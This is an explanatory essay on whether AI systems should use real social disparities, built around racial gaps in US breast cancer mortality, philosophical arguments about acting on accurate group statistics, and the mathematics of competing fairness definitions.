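# When AI systems should reflect existing social disparities, and when they should not

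## The question, and the breast cancer example

AI systems that make predictions or answer questions about people learn from records of how people have fared. Those records come from unequal societies, so they contain differences between social groups, some of which reflect past or present injustice. In the United States, for example, Black women get breast cancer slightly less often than white women but die of it far more often. A model trained on American medical records will learn both facts. Whether a developer should let the model use or state them seems to depend a good deal on what the model is for.

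Researchers use "disparity" to mean any measured difference in outcomes between social groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is unjust. Breast cancer is a good main example because the disparity in its outcomes is large and well measured, and comes partly from tumour biology and partly from the care women get.

### The figures

The American Cancer Society's *Breast Cancer Facts & Figures 2024-2025* (2024) reports that Black women have 5% lower breast cancer incidence (the rate of new diagnoses) than white women but 38% higher mortality. The mortality gap has barely changed since then, and *Black Women and Breast Cancer* (Malhotra, 2026), a Breast Cancer Research Foundation page, puts it at 37%. The table adds detail from *Breast cancer statistics 2024* (Giaquinto, Sung and colleagues, 2024), the journal article behind the society's report.

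| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100,000 a year, 2017–2021 | 131.3 | 137.9 |
| Deaths per 100,000 a year, 2018–2022 | 26.8 | 19.4 |
| Cancer still localised at diagnosis | 58% | 68% |
| Cancer already in distant organs at diagnosis | 8% | 5% |
| Triple-negative tumours, as a share of cases | 19% | 9% |
| Five-year survival when cancer has spread regionally | 79% | 89% |

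The first two rows are base rates, or how common an outcome is in a group. Both are low in absolute terms. According to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Breast Cancer*, about 2.3% of American women die of breast cancer, though that still comes to an estimated 42,140 deaths in 2026.

The gap is fairly recent. In the 1970s, when women were usually diagnosed after symptoms appeared and surgeons commonly removed the whole breast, Black and white women died of breast cancer at similar rates. Giaquinto and colleagues trace the gap to the unequal spread in the 1980s of mammography screening and of drugs that block the hormones many breast tumours depend on. The gap peaked in 2011, when the death rate was 44% higher among Black women than among white women. In 2022 it was 36% higher.

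Despite that history, unequal access does not explain the whole gap. A drug that works only on hormone-sensitive tumours will do less for a group in which a smaller share of tumours are hormone-sensitive, even if every patient gets it.

### What explains the gap

Tumour type is the best-known biological cause. Triple-negative tumours lack the three receptors that the main targeted drugs act on, and they tend to be aggressive. Black women get them about twice as often, for reasons that are unclear. Giaquinto and colleagues point to genetic factors associated with West African ancestry, and also to segregated neighbourhoods, low income and less breastfeeding (breastfeeding lowers risk).

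But tumour type cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appears among women with the more treatable, hormone-sensitive tumours. Black women get these tumours 22% less often than white women but die of them 19% more often.

Women diagnosed late are much less likely to survive. Five-year survival is above 99% for localised cancer, 87% once it has reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and 32% once it has reached distant organs. Black women more often have their mammograms at poorly resourced or unaccredited facilities, go longer between them, and wait longer for follow-up after an abnormal scan. After diagnosis, their treatment more often starts late or stops early, and Giaquinto and colleagues note that this holds regardless of insurance.

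Several teams have tried to work out how much each cause contributes. Ahmedin Jemal and colleagues, in a study that the medical news service MDedge summarised, compared 563,497 Black and white women aged 18 to 64 with stage I to III cancer, which excludes cancer that has reached distant organs. Among those with hormone-sensitive tumours, Black women died at 2.05 times the rate of white women. The researchers then matched the two groups on one more factor at a time:

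- With the same other illnesses, the ratio fell to 1.93.
- With the same insurance as well, it fell to 1.54.
- With the same tumour characteristics, it fell to 1.30.
- With the same treatment, it fell to 1.25.

A ratio of 1 would mean no gap, so the initial excess is 1.05. The drop of 0.39 at the insurance step is 37% of that excess. By the same arithmetic, tumour characteristics account for 23%, other illnesses for 11% and treatment for 5%, which leaves about a quarter unexplained. For early-stage patients with any tumour type, an American Cancer Society press release attributes one third to insurance and about one fifth to tumour characteristics.

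These shares depend on the order of the steps. Insurance affects how early doctors find a cancer and how they treat it, so matching on insurance first counts some of the effects of diagnosis and treatment as effects of insurance. The 5% for treatment is what treatment explained after the researchers matched patients on insurance and tumours, so it does not show that treatment hardly matters.

Other methods produce different estimates. Hines, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Health insurance and neighborhood poverty as mediators of racial disparities*, studied 101,872 women in Florida. After adjustment for age, 25.4% of the Black women and 16.0% of the white women had advanced cancer at diagnosis. Having Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or no insurance explained 17.6% of that difference, and neighbourhood poverty explained 5.3%. Nearly two thirds remained unexplained. An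 earlier study, which used national data and a different method, had estimated insurance's share at 45%, and Hines and colleagues could not fully reconcile the two results. A later analysis of Florida data, *Racialized Economic Segregation and Insurance Disadvantage as Mediators of Racial Disparities*, estimated that segregation and insurance together explained 29%.

Poverty's role is less certain than one might expect. AJMC's *Neighborhood Deprivation Linked to Increased Breast Cancer Deaths for White Women* (2024) describes a study in which living in a deprived neighbourhood was associated with higher breast cancer mortality among white women but not among Black women. But the review *Survival Disparities in US Black Compared to White Women* discusses a large group of Californian patients in which adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced the excess risk for Black women with one common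 type of stage II breast cancer from 51% to 32%.

These studies do not support a biological explanation for the unexplained remainder. Most of them rely on cancer registries, and *Ethnoracial disparities in breast cancer treatment time and survival*, a systematic review, notes that registries often lack the information needed to find the mechanism. An AI model trained on the same registries will lack that information too.

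There is also some direct evidence that good care can offset worse tumours. *Nondisparate Survival of Non-Hispanic Black Women With Breast Cancer* covers 368 Black and 819 white women at Walter Reed, a US military hospital where every patient has insurance and gets care from a team of specialists. The Black women had later-stage and more aggressive cancers, but after adjustment, their five- and ten-year survival did not differ significantly from the white women's. With so few patients, the study could have missed a moderate gap. Still, its result fits with Giaquinto and colleagues' finding that the survival gap was smaller in states that expanded Medicaid than in states that did not.

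### One statistic, four uses

Suppose a health system offers Black women earlier screening because of their higher death rate, using an age rule or a risk calculator. Among women under 50, the death rate is nearly twice as high for Black women as for white women, so some Black women would probably gain years of life from an earlier diagnosis. Black women would also bear most of the harms, including more false alarms, more biopsies, and some treatment for growths that would never have caused trouble. White women would lose little unless appointments were scarce, in which case a white woman with a strong family history might wait behind a Black woman with none.

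A doctor or a chatbot might instead use the figure to give a patient her prognosis. But 38% is the wrong number for this, because it compares deaths among all women, most of whom never have breast cancer. A patient needs to know how women with her stage and type of cancer have done. If her cancer is localised, her race should change the forecast little, since Black and white women have similar survival at that stage, according to the American Cancer Society's *Breast cancer incidence still rises and death rate still declines*. If it has spread regionally, the ten-point gap in the table is real, and a forecast drawn mostly from white patients would be too hopeful for many Black women. Taking the gap into account helps those women, but it disadvantages a Black patient with good insurance and a good hospital, whose forecast becomes gloomier partly because other women got their chemotherapy late.

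Deciding who gets an aggressive treatment is harder, because the same figure can support opposite decisions. A hospital might reason that Black patients face a higher risk and should get stronger chemotherapy sooner. That would help women with fast-growing tumours but expose women with slow-growing ones to toxic drugs for little benefit. If a costly treatment were in short supply, the hospital might instead give it to the patients with the best expected survival. Black women would then rank lower, in part because earlier Black patients had received worse care. Fewer of them would get the treatment and more would die, and the next set of records would appear to confirm the ranking.

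Life insurance is another example. Black women have 7.4 more breast cancer deaths per 100,000 a year than white women, so on a policy that pays $100,000 the expected extra cost is about $7.40 a year, averaged over all ages. If an insurer charged Black women for this, its prices would match its expected costs more closely, and white customers might pay a little less. Black women would pay more, including the great majority who will never die of breast cancer, and the higher price would not reduce anyone's risk. They would be paying partly for the effects of worse health insurance earlier in life.

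The insurer's figure is as accurate as the screening programme's, so accuracy alone cannot determine which uses are acceptable. It also matters whether the use reduces the burden on the women concerned or adds to it.

### How a disparity gets into a model

A disparity can enter a model through its inputs, through the recorded outcome it learns to predict, or through the text or decision it produces.

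A model's inputs are the facts about each person that it uses. Race adjustment means using a patient's recorded race as an input to a medical formula or model. A race-blind model does not use race as an input, but it could still partly reconstruct race from other inputs, such as addresses and insurance details. In the Florida data of Hines and colleagues, 44.3% of the Black women lived in high-poverty neighbourhoods, compared with 11.8% of the white women, and 23.4% of the Black women had Medicaid or no insurance, compared with 7.7% of the white women.

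Race is often a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another. In a cancer model, it may stand in for ancestry, income, the quality of the local hospital or the way doctors treat the patient, and it is a rough substitute for any of these. For instance, Black women born in the Caribbean survive breast cancer at higher rates than Black women born in the United States.

Inputs can also contain errors that differ by group. In a 2021 national survey, 73% of Black women aged 40 and over reported a mammogram in the past two years, compared with 68% of white women. But Hines and colleagues cite validation studies in which women overstated their screening and Black women did so more, and a pooled analysis that found 13% lower odds of screening among Black women. Genetic tests pose a similar problem. Fewer Black women have them, so when a record shows no harmful BRCA mutation (an inherited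 change that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer), it may only mean that the woman wasn't tested.

Problems with the recorded outcome are easier to overlook. A developer who wants to predict which patients need surgery might train a model on which patients had it. In Florida, 20.4% of the Black patients had no surgery within 120 days of diagnosis, against 8.9% of the white patients. Some of these women had cancer too advanced for surgery to be the standard treatment, while others presumably needed an operation and did not get one. All of them appear in the data simply as having had no surgery, so the model would learn to underestimate how often Black women need it. This is label bias, an error that arises when the recorded outcome misstates the real outcome more for one group than for another. It often comes from a poor proxy, as when a care programme predicts patients' health spending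 instead of their health needs.

An accurate record of an unjust outcome is a different problem from label bias. If a woman dies because a clinic lost her test results, and the registry correctly records a death from breast cancer, the label is not biased. A model trained on her case learns accurate information, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that her death was unavoidable.

Finally, a disparity can enter at the output, even when the inputs and recorded outcomes are sound. A hospital might choose a cut-off score for extra care that excludes most of the Black patients who would benefit. A language model might bring up race with a patient whose localised tumour makes it nearly irrelevant. Or it might not mention race when a 35-year-old Black woman asks whether she is too young to worry about a lump, even though Black women have the highest incidence of breast cancer of any group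 before age 40.

### Bias, predictions and decisions

People who argue about these cases often use "bias" in two senses. Statistical bias is systematic error, as when a model's risk estimates for a group are consistently too low. Social bias is unjust treatment of people because of the group they belong to.

Statistical bias and injustice can each occur without the other. Suppose a model gives 1,000 Black women with breast cancer a 20% risk of dying within five years, and about 200 of them die. These estimates are calibrated, meaning that the predicted risk matches the share of patients who die, so they show no statistical bias on average. A hospital that used them to deny the women treatment could still be acting unjustly. Conversely, a badly adjusted scanner that overstates every patient's tumour size by the same amount produces statistical bias without singling anyone out.

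The hospital example also depends on the difference between a prediction and the decision based on it. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen. To decide what to do, a hospital must also judge how bad each kind of mistake would be and estimate what its own action would change. Past survival figures are weak evidence of what that action would change, because they describe how women did under the care they received. A Black patient's low predicted survival may mean that treatment will not help her, or that women like her went without treatment that would have helped. A doctor cannot tell which from the prediction alone.

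A developer can therefore make two opposite errors. The first is to erase a difference that matters, so that a young Black woman with a lump is reassured based on the average for all women her age. Removing race from every model risks this error. Always following the data risks the opposite error of carrying forward a harmful difference, so that she is offered less care because earlier patients received poor care.

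## Moral arguments about acting on true generalisations

Philosophers and legal scholars were debating the use of accurate group statistics long before machine learning. Many of them use the term statistical discrimination for treating people differently based on inferences about their group. *Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) gives the example of an employer who turns away women of childbearing age, expecting them to take time off to have children. Most people would object even if the employer were right about the odds. Explaining why is hard, and the proposed explanations lead to different advice for a hospital or an AI developer.

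### The case for generalising

The best-known defence of generalising, by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, discusses dogs at length. In the 1980s many American towns banned pit bulls after a series of attacks. Owners protested that the bans punished good-natured dogs for the behaviour of a vicious few, and the Harvard Gazette (2003) reported that some called this "canine racism". According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, pit bulls made up only 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded human deaths from dog bites. Almost no pit bull ever kills anyone, but on those figures a pit bull was roughly 250 times as likely as another dog to have done so. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Schauer (2003) argues that differences of this kind make it reasonable to single out a breed.

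The owners wanted officials to judge each dog on its own behaviour. Testing every dog would be expensive, and waiting for each dog's first bite would be worse. A test would also rest on a generalisation, because an official who bans a dog for attacking a child-sized doll must assume that dogs that attack dolls tend to attack children. A doctor who ignores the statistics and relies on her impression of a patient generalises too, because she bases that impression on other patients she remembers.

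One argument for acting on true generalisations is that every prediction about an individual rests on what happened to similar individuals, so a decision-maker can choose between generalisations but cannot avoid them. On this view, accuracy is a reason to use a generalisation, because more accurate ones lead to fewer mistakes.

Schauer accepts, however, that even a sound generalisation may have to give way to justice. He concedes that airport screening would be more effective if it took account of Middle Eastern ethnicity, but he opposes this because security staff would probably give such a noticeable trait too much weight, and the burden would fall on young men of Middle Eastern appearance. He adds that leaving ethnicity out mostly means that travellers must arrive half an hour earlier. He defends the ban on sex discrimination on the similar ground that people tend to exaggerate the differences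 between men and women, and a rule that makes everyone underuse those differences corrects for this.

The worry that people will overuse race as evidence is weaker for software, because a model can give race a fixed weight that matches the data, which a tired security guard cannot do. But the worry still applies when a doctor reads the model's output, because a doctor who sees that race contributed to it may give race extra weight. A fixed weight also does not change who bears the burden of the generalisation.

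In *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it*, a review of Schauer's book, Sugden points out that Schauer endorses statistical evidence in civil trials but does not extend the argument to criminal trials, where it seems to apply equally well. If there is a good reason to treat criminal trials differently, it presumably concerns what a conviction does to a person rather than how accurate the evidence is.

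Sandra Mayson, who writes about tools that predict reoffending, starts from much the same premise about prediction but reaches a gloomier conclusion. She argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that all prediction uses the past to guess at the future, so any method of prediction will carry forward the inequalities of a racially stratified society. Dropping the inputs that correlate with race will not solve this, and neither will replacing the algorithm with a judge. This seems right, and it limits the defence of generalising. Even if some grouping of people is unavoidable, grouping them by race may not be, and someone who loses out because of a true generalisation may still have a complaint.

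### Adding to an earlier injustice

To explain the moral objection to acting on true generalisations, Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes data that injustice has made inaccurate, as in label bias, from accurate data about people whom injustice has left with fewer skills, less money or worse health. Better measurement can correct the inaccurate data but not the disadvantage, so she expects accurate records of that disadvantage to make up more of the problem as data collection improves.

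Her argument about them has five steps:

1. A person has suffered an injustice, which has left her with some trait that a decision-maker cares about.
2. The decision-maker takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for treating her less well.
3. That treatment deepens or entrenches the harm.
4. A decision-maker who does this bears some responsibility for the added harm, even without any part in the original wrong.
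5. The decision-maker therefore has a moral reason not to do it, though other reasons can outweigh this one.

One of Hellman's examples is Aliyah, who went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded and who lacks the skills employers want. An employer who turns her down is responding to her skills and may know nothing about her school. Hellman still counts this as compounding injustice, because the employer chose the hiring criteria in a society where some applicants had bad schools. Her earlier article *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* draws the idea from a 1969 American court case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

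In her machine learning example, employers have discriminated against Darnell because he is Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender knows that judging applicants by income disadvantages Black borrowers, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment and ends up with credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may well have damaged Darnell's credit and, through stress, his health. It may even have affected his chances of marrying, since men with low salaries marry less. The lender would probably still turn him down, for much the same underlying reason.

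Hellman thinks that to avoid this, developers must explicitly program the algorithm to look for predictors that also reduce the disparity. If accuracy barely drops, they have found a better model. A large drop shows them how heavily the more accurate model depended on the effects of injustice.

She makes only a modest claim for the principle. If a man became abusive because someone abused him, his partner may still leave him, even though leaving adds to the harm he has suffered. In hiring, the principle might help only candidates who fall just short. A decision-maker needs good grounds, not proof, for thinking that injustice caused a disparity, but the less likely this is, the weaker the reason the principle gives. For breast cancer, that reason has some force, but how much is uncertain, because studies have left between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the gaps in mortality and late diagnosis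 unexplained.

Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar, agrees that acting on accurate predictions can be wrong but doubts that compounding injustice is what makes it wrong. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) suggests other reasons why Hellman's examples seem wrong. One is that the victims are already badly off through no fault of their own, and it is bad to make such people worse off, whether a wrong or bad luck put them there. Another is that someone who profits from an injustice seems to accept it. Both reasons apply to Hellman's example of a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has beaten her.

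Eidelson describes a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. Childhood abuse has made one prisoner more prone to violence, so he scores badly and stays in prison. The state has compounded the injustice of the abuse, because it has acted on an effect of the abuse and made the victim worse off. But the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and the state is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

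Eidelson also describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice but loses an opportunity because of statistics about Black candidates. The decision compounds no earlier wrong against her, yet it seems objectionable in the same way. So he thinks the compounding principle rules out some acceptable decisions and fails to rule out some bad ones.

His own explanation is what he calls patterned inequality. When advantage in a society tracks race, people start to use race as a guide to skill or reliability. Those who expect to be turned away have less reason to acquire the skills, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the losses, and stigma reduces other people's sympathy. Decisions based on accurate predictions sustain these effects, and would do so even if the predictions were perfect.

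This argument depends on a decision's consequences. The history of the pattern does not matter, because an identical pattern with an innocent origin would do the same damage. Eidelson accepts that the less equal option can have better consequences. If a bank relaxed its lending rules and many of the new Black borrowers then lost their homes, the stricter rules might have been better.

Hellman has stood by her view and, Eidelson reports, suggested that the two of them may simply have different intuitions about these cases. His account has a drawback that hers avoids. On his view, the law protects particular people because helping them improves the pattern, and he accepts that others who are just as badly off get no such help. Aliyah might reasonably feel that her complaint is about what happened to her rather than about the pattern.

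Lippert-Rasmussen takes a position in between. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. This view keeps the focus on the individual but does not require the new harm to follow from the old one. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he adds that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely breach some versions of the duty not to compound injustice.

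The table compares these explanations using the earlier example of a hospital that gives a scarce treatment to the patients with the best expected survival. It applies each explanation to Black women who are accurately forecast to have poor survival.

| What the hospital does | Does it compound an injustice? | Does it maintain patterned inequality? | Does it further harm someone unjustly worse off? |
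|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a woman whose cancer was advanced because an underfunded clinic missed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses a woman whose poor forecast comes only from the biology of her tumour | No | Yes, if such refusals fall mostly on Black women | Only if she is unjustly worse off in other ways |
| Refuses a woman who has always had excellent care, because of survival figures for Black women | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
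| Offers extra care to any of these women because of the same forecast | No, unless the care harms her | No, and it may weaken the pattern | No, unless the care harms her |

The explanations agree about the woman whose clinic missed her cancer, but even she has no automatic claim to the treatment. If it would not have helped her, refusing it adds little to the harm she has already suffered, and her survival forecast alone is not enough to determine whether it would have helped.

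Offering more care easily passes Hellman's test, because it responds to the effects of an injustice without making the victim worse off. But her argument does not obviously support using race to decide who gets the offer. A white woman whose cancer the same clinic missed has suffered the same failure of care, and a programme for Black women would exclude her. A hospital that followed Hellman's argument closely would look for patients whose diagnoses were missed or delayed. Eidelson's argument would give it a further reason to care about the racial make-up of the group it helped.

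### Judging one woman by her group

A patient might make the simpler complaint that the hospital judged her by what happened to other women. This complaint does not depend on any past injustice, so a white man could make it too.

In *We Are All Different* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating people as individuals cannot mean avoiding statistics, because evidence about an individual also works through generalisations. More plausibly, it means using the relevant information that is reasonably available. By that standard, a model that considers a patient's race along with her tumour type, stage and treatment may treat her more as an individual than a doctor who ignores race and knows little else about her. People can also fail to treat someone as an individual without using any statistics, for instance by not listening to her.

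Treating people as individuals may not always be desirable, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen for the view that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences between people. For example, airports scan everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people see this as the fair way to do it.

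Eidelson thinks the complaint is more specifically about respect for a person's autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, using statistics about race or sex can be fair as long as one also pays attention to how a person's own choices set her apart from the group.

In breast cancer treatment, for example, some patients take hormone-blocking tablets for years, and Black women more often stop early. A doctor who hesitates to prescribe the tablets to a Black patient for that reason, without checking whether she has collected every previous prescription, ignores evidence of how she actually behaves. If he instead tests her tumour promptly because Black women have more triple-negative cancers, he assumes nothing about her choices. On this account, a developer should be more careful about using race to predict patients' behaviour than to make predictions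 about their tumours.

This is helpful but leaves some gaps. A new patient may have no record of past prescriptions, so the group figure might be the best guess available. A patient with an unusually slow-growing tumour can also lose as much from a crude forecast as a patient with an unusually good record of taking her tablets. The patient with the tumour would complain that the hospital was inaccurate or careless, and her complaint doesn't seem any less serious than the other patient's.

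Mistakes about unusual people also matter more when many institutions make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about a lending model whose training data happen to include several people named Jamila who defaulted. Creel and Hellman see no special moral problem in the arbitrariness itself if one bank turns down a reliable borrower because her name is Jamila. But if every bank uses the same model, or trains its own model on the same data, she cannot borrow at all. Similarly, a patient whom one doctor misjudges can get a second opinion, but this won't help much if both doctors consult the same system.

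### Whether a belief can wrong someone

These arguments are about how people treat each other. Some philosophers think that believing something about a person based on group statistics can be a problem, even if nobody acts on the belief.

Tamar Gendler discusses a case in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat-check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black men in the building worked there, her guess followed the base rate, but it was still insulting.

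Gendler argues that people who reject racism but live in a society organised by race must either ignore relevant facts about how race relates to jobs, income and so on, or take in those facts and spend mental effort holding back the associations that come with them. Both options have an epistemic cost, meaning that they make it harder to know things or think clearly. She concludes only that avoiding the base rates has a downside, not that people should act on them. In medicine, avoiding them can do serious harm, as when a doctor reassures a young Black woman about a lump that should have been scanned.

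Rima Basu and others doubt that there is a dilemma of this kind, because they do not think such beliefs are justified. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Basu gives the example of a person who infers from a man's race that he is a bad tipper. She argues that this belief wrongs the man even if the statistics support it.

A related view is moral encroachment, which *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?* (Marley 2023) sums up as the idea that a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake. A 90% chance might justify believing that a diner will order coffee, since nobody minds if the belief is false. But mistakenly believing that he is mean, or that he works in the cloakroom, wrongs him, so those beliefs need better support than a group statistic can give. If this is right, the woman at the club had too little evidence for her belief, so she did not have to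 choose between being rational and being decent.

Georgi Gardiner defends the more traditional view, evidentialism, on which only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) she considers a firm where most of the women are administrative assistants. That fact supports the belief that a woman in the corridor is probably an assistant, but not the belief that she is one. Anyone who assumes she is one has gone beyond the evidence, so Gardiner can explain the mistake without appealing to moral stakes. If someone believes only that the woman is probably an assistant, Gardiner looks for the moral fault in the understanding that surrounds the belief, such as why he thinks most of the women are assistants and why he was guessing at her job.

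The medical cases seem to favour Gardiner. Moral encroachment works best when a mistake in one direction is much worse than a mistake in the other, but in medicine both are often bad. A doctor who demanded extra evidence before believing that a young Black woman's risk is above average might put off a scan she needs. A defender of moral encroachment could reply that this belief is only about a level of risk, that the data support it well, and that it insults nobody. But this reply depends on Gardiner's distinction between a probability and an outright claim.

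The distinction also applies to AI systems. About 19% of breast cancers in Black women are triple-negative, compared with 9% in white women. A chatbot that tells a Black patient this gives her accurate information, but if it tells her to expect a triple-negative tumour, it will be wrong about four times in five.

### True figures and false causes

Even a carefully stated probability can mislead people about why it is true. Sally Haslanger's *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2011) discusses this problem in generics, which are general statements without a number, such as "women are more submissive than men". A speaker may be able to point to facts that support the statement, but listeners will ordinarily infer that those facts hold because of something about women themselves. That inference is false if women's position in society explains the behaviour. This makes the statement hard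 to answer well, because calling it false seems to deny the facts, while calling it true seems to accept the inference.

"Black women are more likely to die of breast cancer" could mislead in the same way. A listener might attribute the whole difference to biology, but in one large comparison of women with hormone-sensitive tumours, differences in insurance accounted for more than a third of the excess deaths.

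Munton's *Beyond accuracy* (2019) describes a more general flaw, which also affects statistics with no ethical significance. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning whether one can legitimately extend it to new cases. People who learn a statistic also form an implicit idea of the circumstances in which it would hold, and this idea can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate. For example, a commuter may know that trains from her station usually run late and wrongly expect this to continue after engineers replace the faulty signals.

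In a small study of the Walter Reed military hospital, where every patient had insurance, researchers found no significant racial gap in breast cancer survival. Someone who thought the gap was innate would have expected to find it there too. A model trained on national records might be too pessimistic about Black women treated at Walter Reed, and it would then make the error Munton describes even though nobody had drawn a conclusion about biology. Developers can test for this problem more easily than for most of the wrongs that philosophers discuss, because they can check whether a disparity persists where one of its suspected causes is absent.

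One objection is that speakers are not responsible for every inference listeners draw from a true statement, especially when many listeners know the history. This has some merit, but a company whose chatbot repeats the statement to millions of people can predict some of those inferences and has less excuse for ignoring them. Search engines have faced similar criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Latanya Sweeney in which searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to bring up a result related to an arrest record. It notes that scholars consider such results unfair even if the underlying rates differ between groups.

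A stronger objection is that researchers often disagree about the causes. A chatbot that attributed the whole breast cancer gap to unequal care would also mislead people, because it would hide the difference in tumour types, which patients need to know about. So a rule that every statistic must come with its cause would be too strict. It seems more reasonable for a model to give the known causes, and state that part of the gap is unexplained, when the answer affects what the listener is likely to conclude or do.

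### Where the authors agree and disagree

None of these authors defends inaccurate generalisations, and none of those who write about decisions thinks accuracy alone justifies a generalisation. Schauer allows justice to override a sound generalisation. Hinsch is unusually friendly to statistical methods. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), he holds that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for each demographic group, but he adds separate requirements of distributive justice for procedures that select people.

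Given these arguments, acting on a true disparity seems fairly easy to defend under some conditions. The figure should hold where people use it, not only in the records it came from. They should treat it as a probability and look at better evidence about the individual when that is easy to get, unless there is a good reason to treat everyone alike. The decision should leave the people it concerns better off, or at least not deepen a disadvantage they already have. Earlier screening for Black women could meet all of these conditions if its benefits outweigh the false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

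The authors disagree about most other points. Hellman thinks it matters whether a disadvantage came from a wrong, although she leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Eidelson gives most weight to how the decision will affect the pattern, and some to whether it burdens people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. Basu thinks a belief can wrong someone even if it never affects how anyone treats them, while Gardiner thinks a belief that fits the evidence cannot be morally assessed on its own.

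These arguments also give little guidance on how much accuracy to give up when it conflicts with other moral concerns. Hellman comes closest when she remarks that the duty not to compound injustice may make a difference only at the margins. A hospital that followed this view would give the scarce treatment to the woman whose cancer the clinic missed if her forecast was slightly worse than another patient's, but probably not if it was much worse.

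## What mathematics can and cannot settle

Computer scientists have tried to make questions like these precise by writing definitions of fairness that a program can check. For example, a developer can test whether a model makes mistakes equally often for Black and white patients. A few theorems show which of these definitions can hold together. But choosing between the definitions requires assumptions about where the data came from and which differences between people should count, and the data alone cannot justify those assumptions.

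### People and their records

A college might want to admit students with grit, but it can see only their answers to a questionnaire about grit. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) calls the traits that matter for a decision the construct space, and the data about people the observed space. For a breast cancer model, the construct space might include whether a woman needs surgery, while the observed space records only whether she had it.

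On their definition, a decision procedure is fair if people who are similar in the traits that matter get similar decisions. Nobody can see those traits directly, so a developer has to assume something about how they relate to the data. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get" means that the data show people more or less as they are. If two patients look similar on paper, they are similar.
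- "We're all equal" means that the groups are alike in the traits that matter. If the data show a large gap between groups, the data are distorted.

People can also hold the second assumption as a moral position, which doesn't change the mathematics. They may accept that the groups differ now but think that decisions should ignore the differences because they come from things outside anyone's control, such as bad local schools.

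The right method depends on what a developer assumes about the data and the groups. If the data are accurate, a developer can make fair decisions by treating people with similar data similarly. If the groups are really alike, a developer can avoid discrimination by giving each group a similar spread of decisions. Using the wrong method does harm, because treating similar records alike passes on any distortion in them, and forcing equal results on accurate data gives different decisions to people who are relevantly the same.

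The data cannot show which assumption is right. For example, two clinics could each have 1,000 patients. At Eastside, 200 patients have a disease, but doctors have recorded only half of the cases. At Westside, 100 patients have it, and doctors have recorded them all. Both sets of records show 100 cases, so a model that perfectly matches the records predicts a 10% risk at both clinics. This is correct at Westside but half the true rate at Eastside. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem, and neither would the usual accuracy checks, because they compare predictions with the same records. A model that correctly found all 200 sick patients at Eastside would score worse on these checks, because 100 of them would count as false alarms.

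Telling the clinics apart requires evidence from outside the records, such as thorough tests of a random sample of Eastside patients. This is expensive but possible for many diseases. It's much harder for something like grit, which has no definitive test.

Neither assumption fits breast cancer well. The groups are not alike, because Black women get more triple-negative tumours, and the data are not fully accurate, because Black women's genetic test and mammogram records are less reliable. Friedler and colleagues point out that distorted data and true group differences can exist together, and they show that both methods can then discriminate. It seems more sensible to decide separately how far to trust each measurement. A laboratory's report of a tumour's type is probably close to the truth, while a record of past surgery is a poor guide to who needed it. Developers of real medical tools have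 made the mistake of using past treatment as a measure of need.

Better measurement cannot remove all unfairness. Friedler and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no decision cannot treat all similar people similarly, even with accurate data, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

### A conflict that accurate data does not remove

Even when the records are accurate, two reasonable tests of fairness can conflict. In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 Black women and 1,000 white women for breast cancer, and the cancer will return in 20% of the Black women and 12% of the white women. A model gives each woman a risk score of either 50% or 10%. The model is calibrated for both groups, meaning that in each group the cancer returns in half of the women who score 50% and a tenth of those who score 10%. The hospital offers extra scans to every woman who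 scores 50%.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer returns | 200 | 120 |
| Scored 50%, so flagged | 250 | 50 |
| Flagged, and cancer returns | 125 | 25 |
| Flagged, but cancer does not return | 125 | 25 |
| Not flagged, but cancer returns | 75 | 95 |
| False positive rate | 125 of 800, or 16% | 25 of 880, or 3% |
| Missed-case rate | 75 of 200, or 38% | 95 of 120, or 79% |

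The false positive rate is the share of women without a recurrence whom the hospital flags. The missed-case rate is the share of women with a recurrence whom it fails to flag. Both rates differ greatly between the groups, although a score of 50% means the same thing for everyone.

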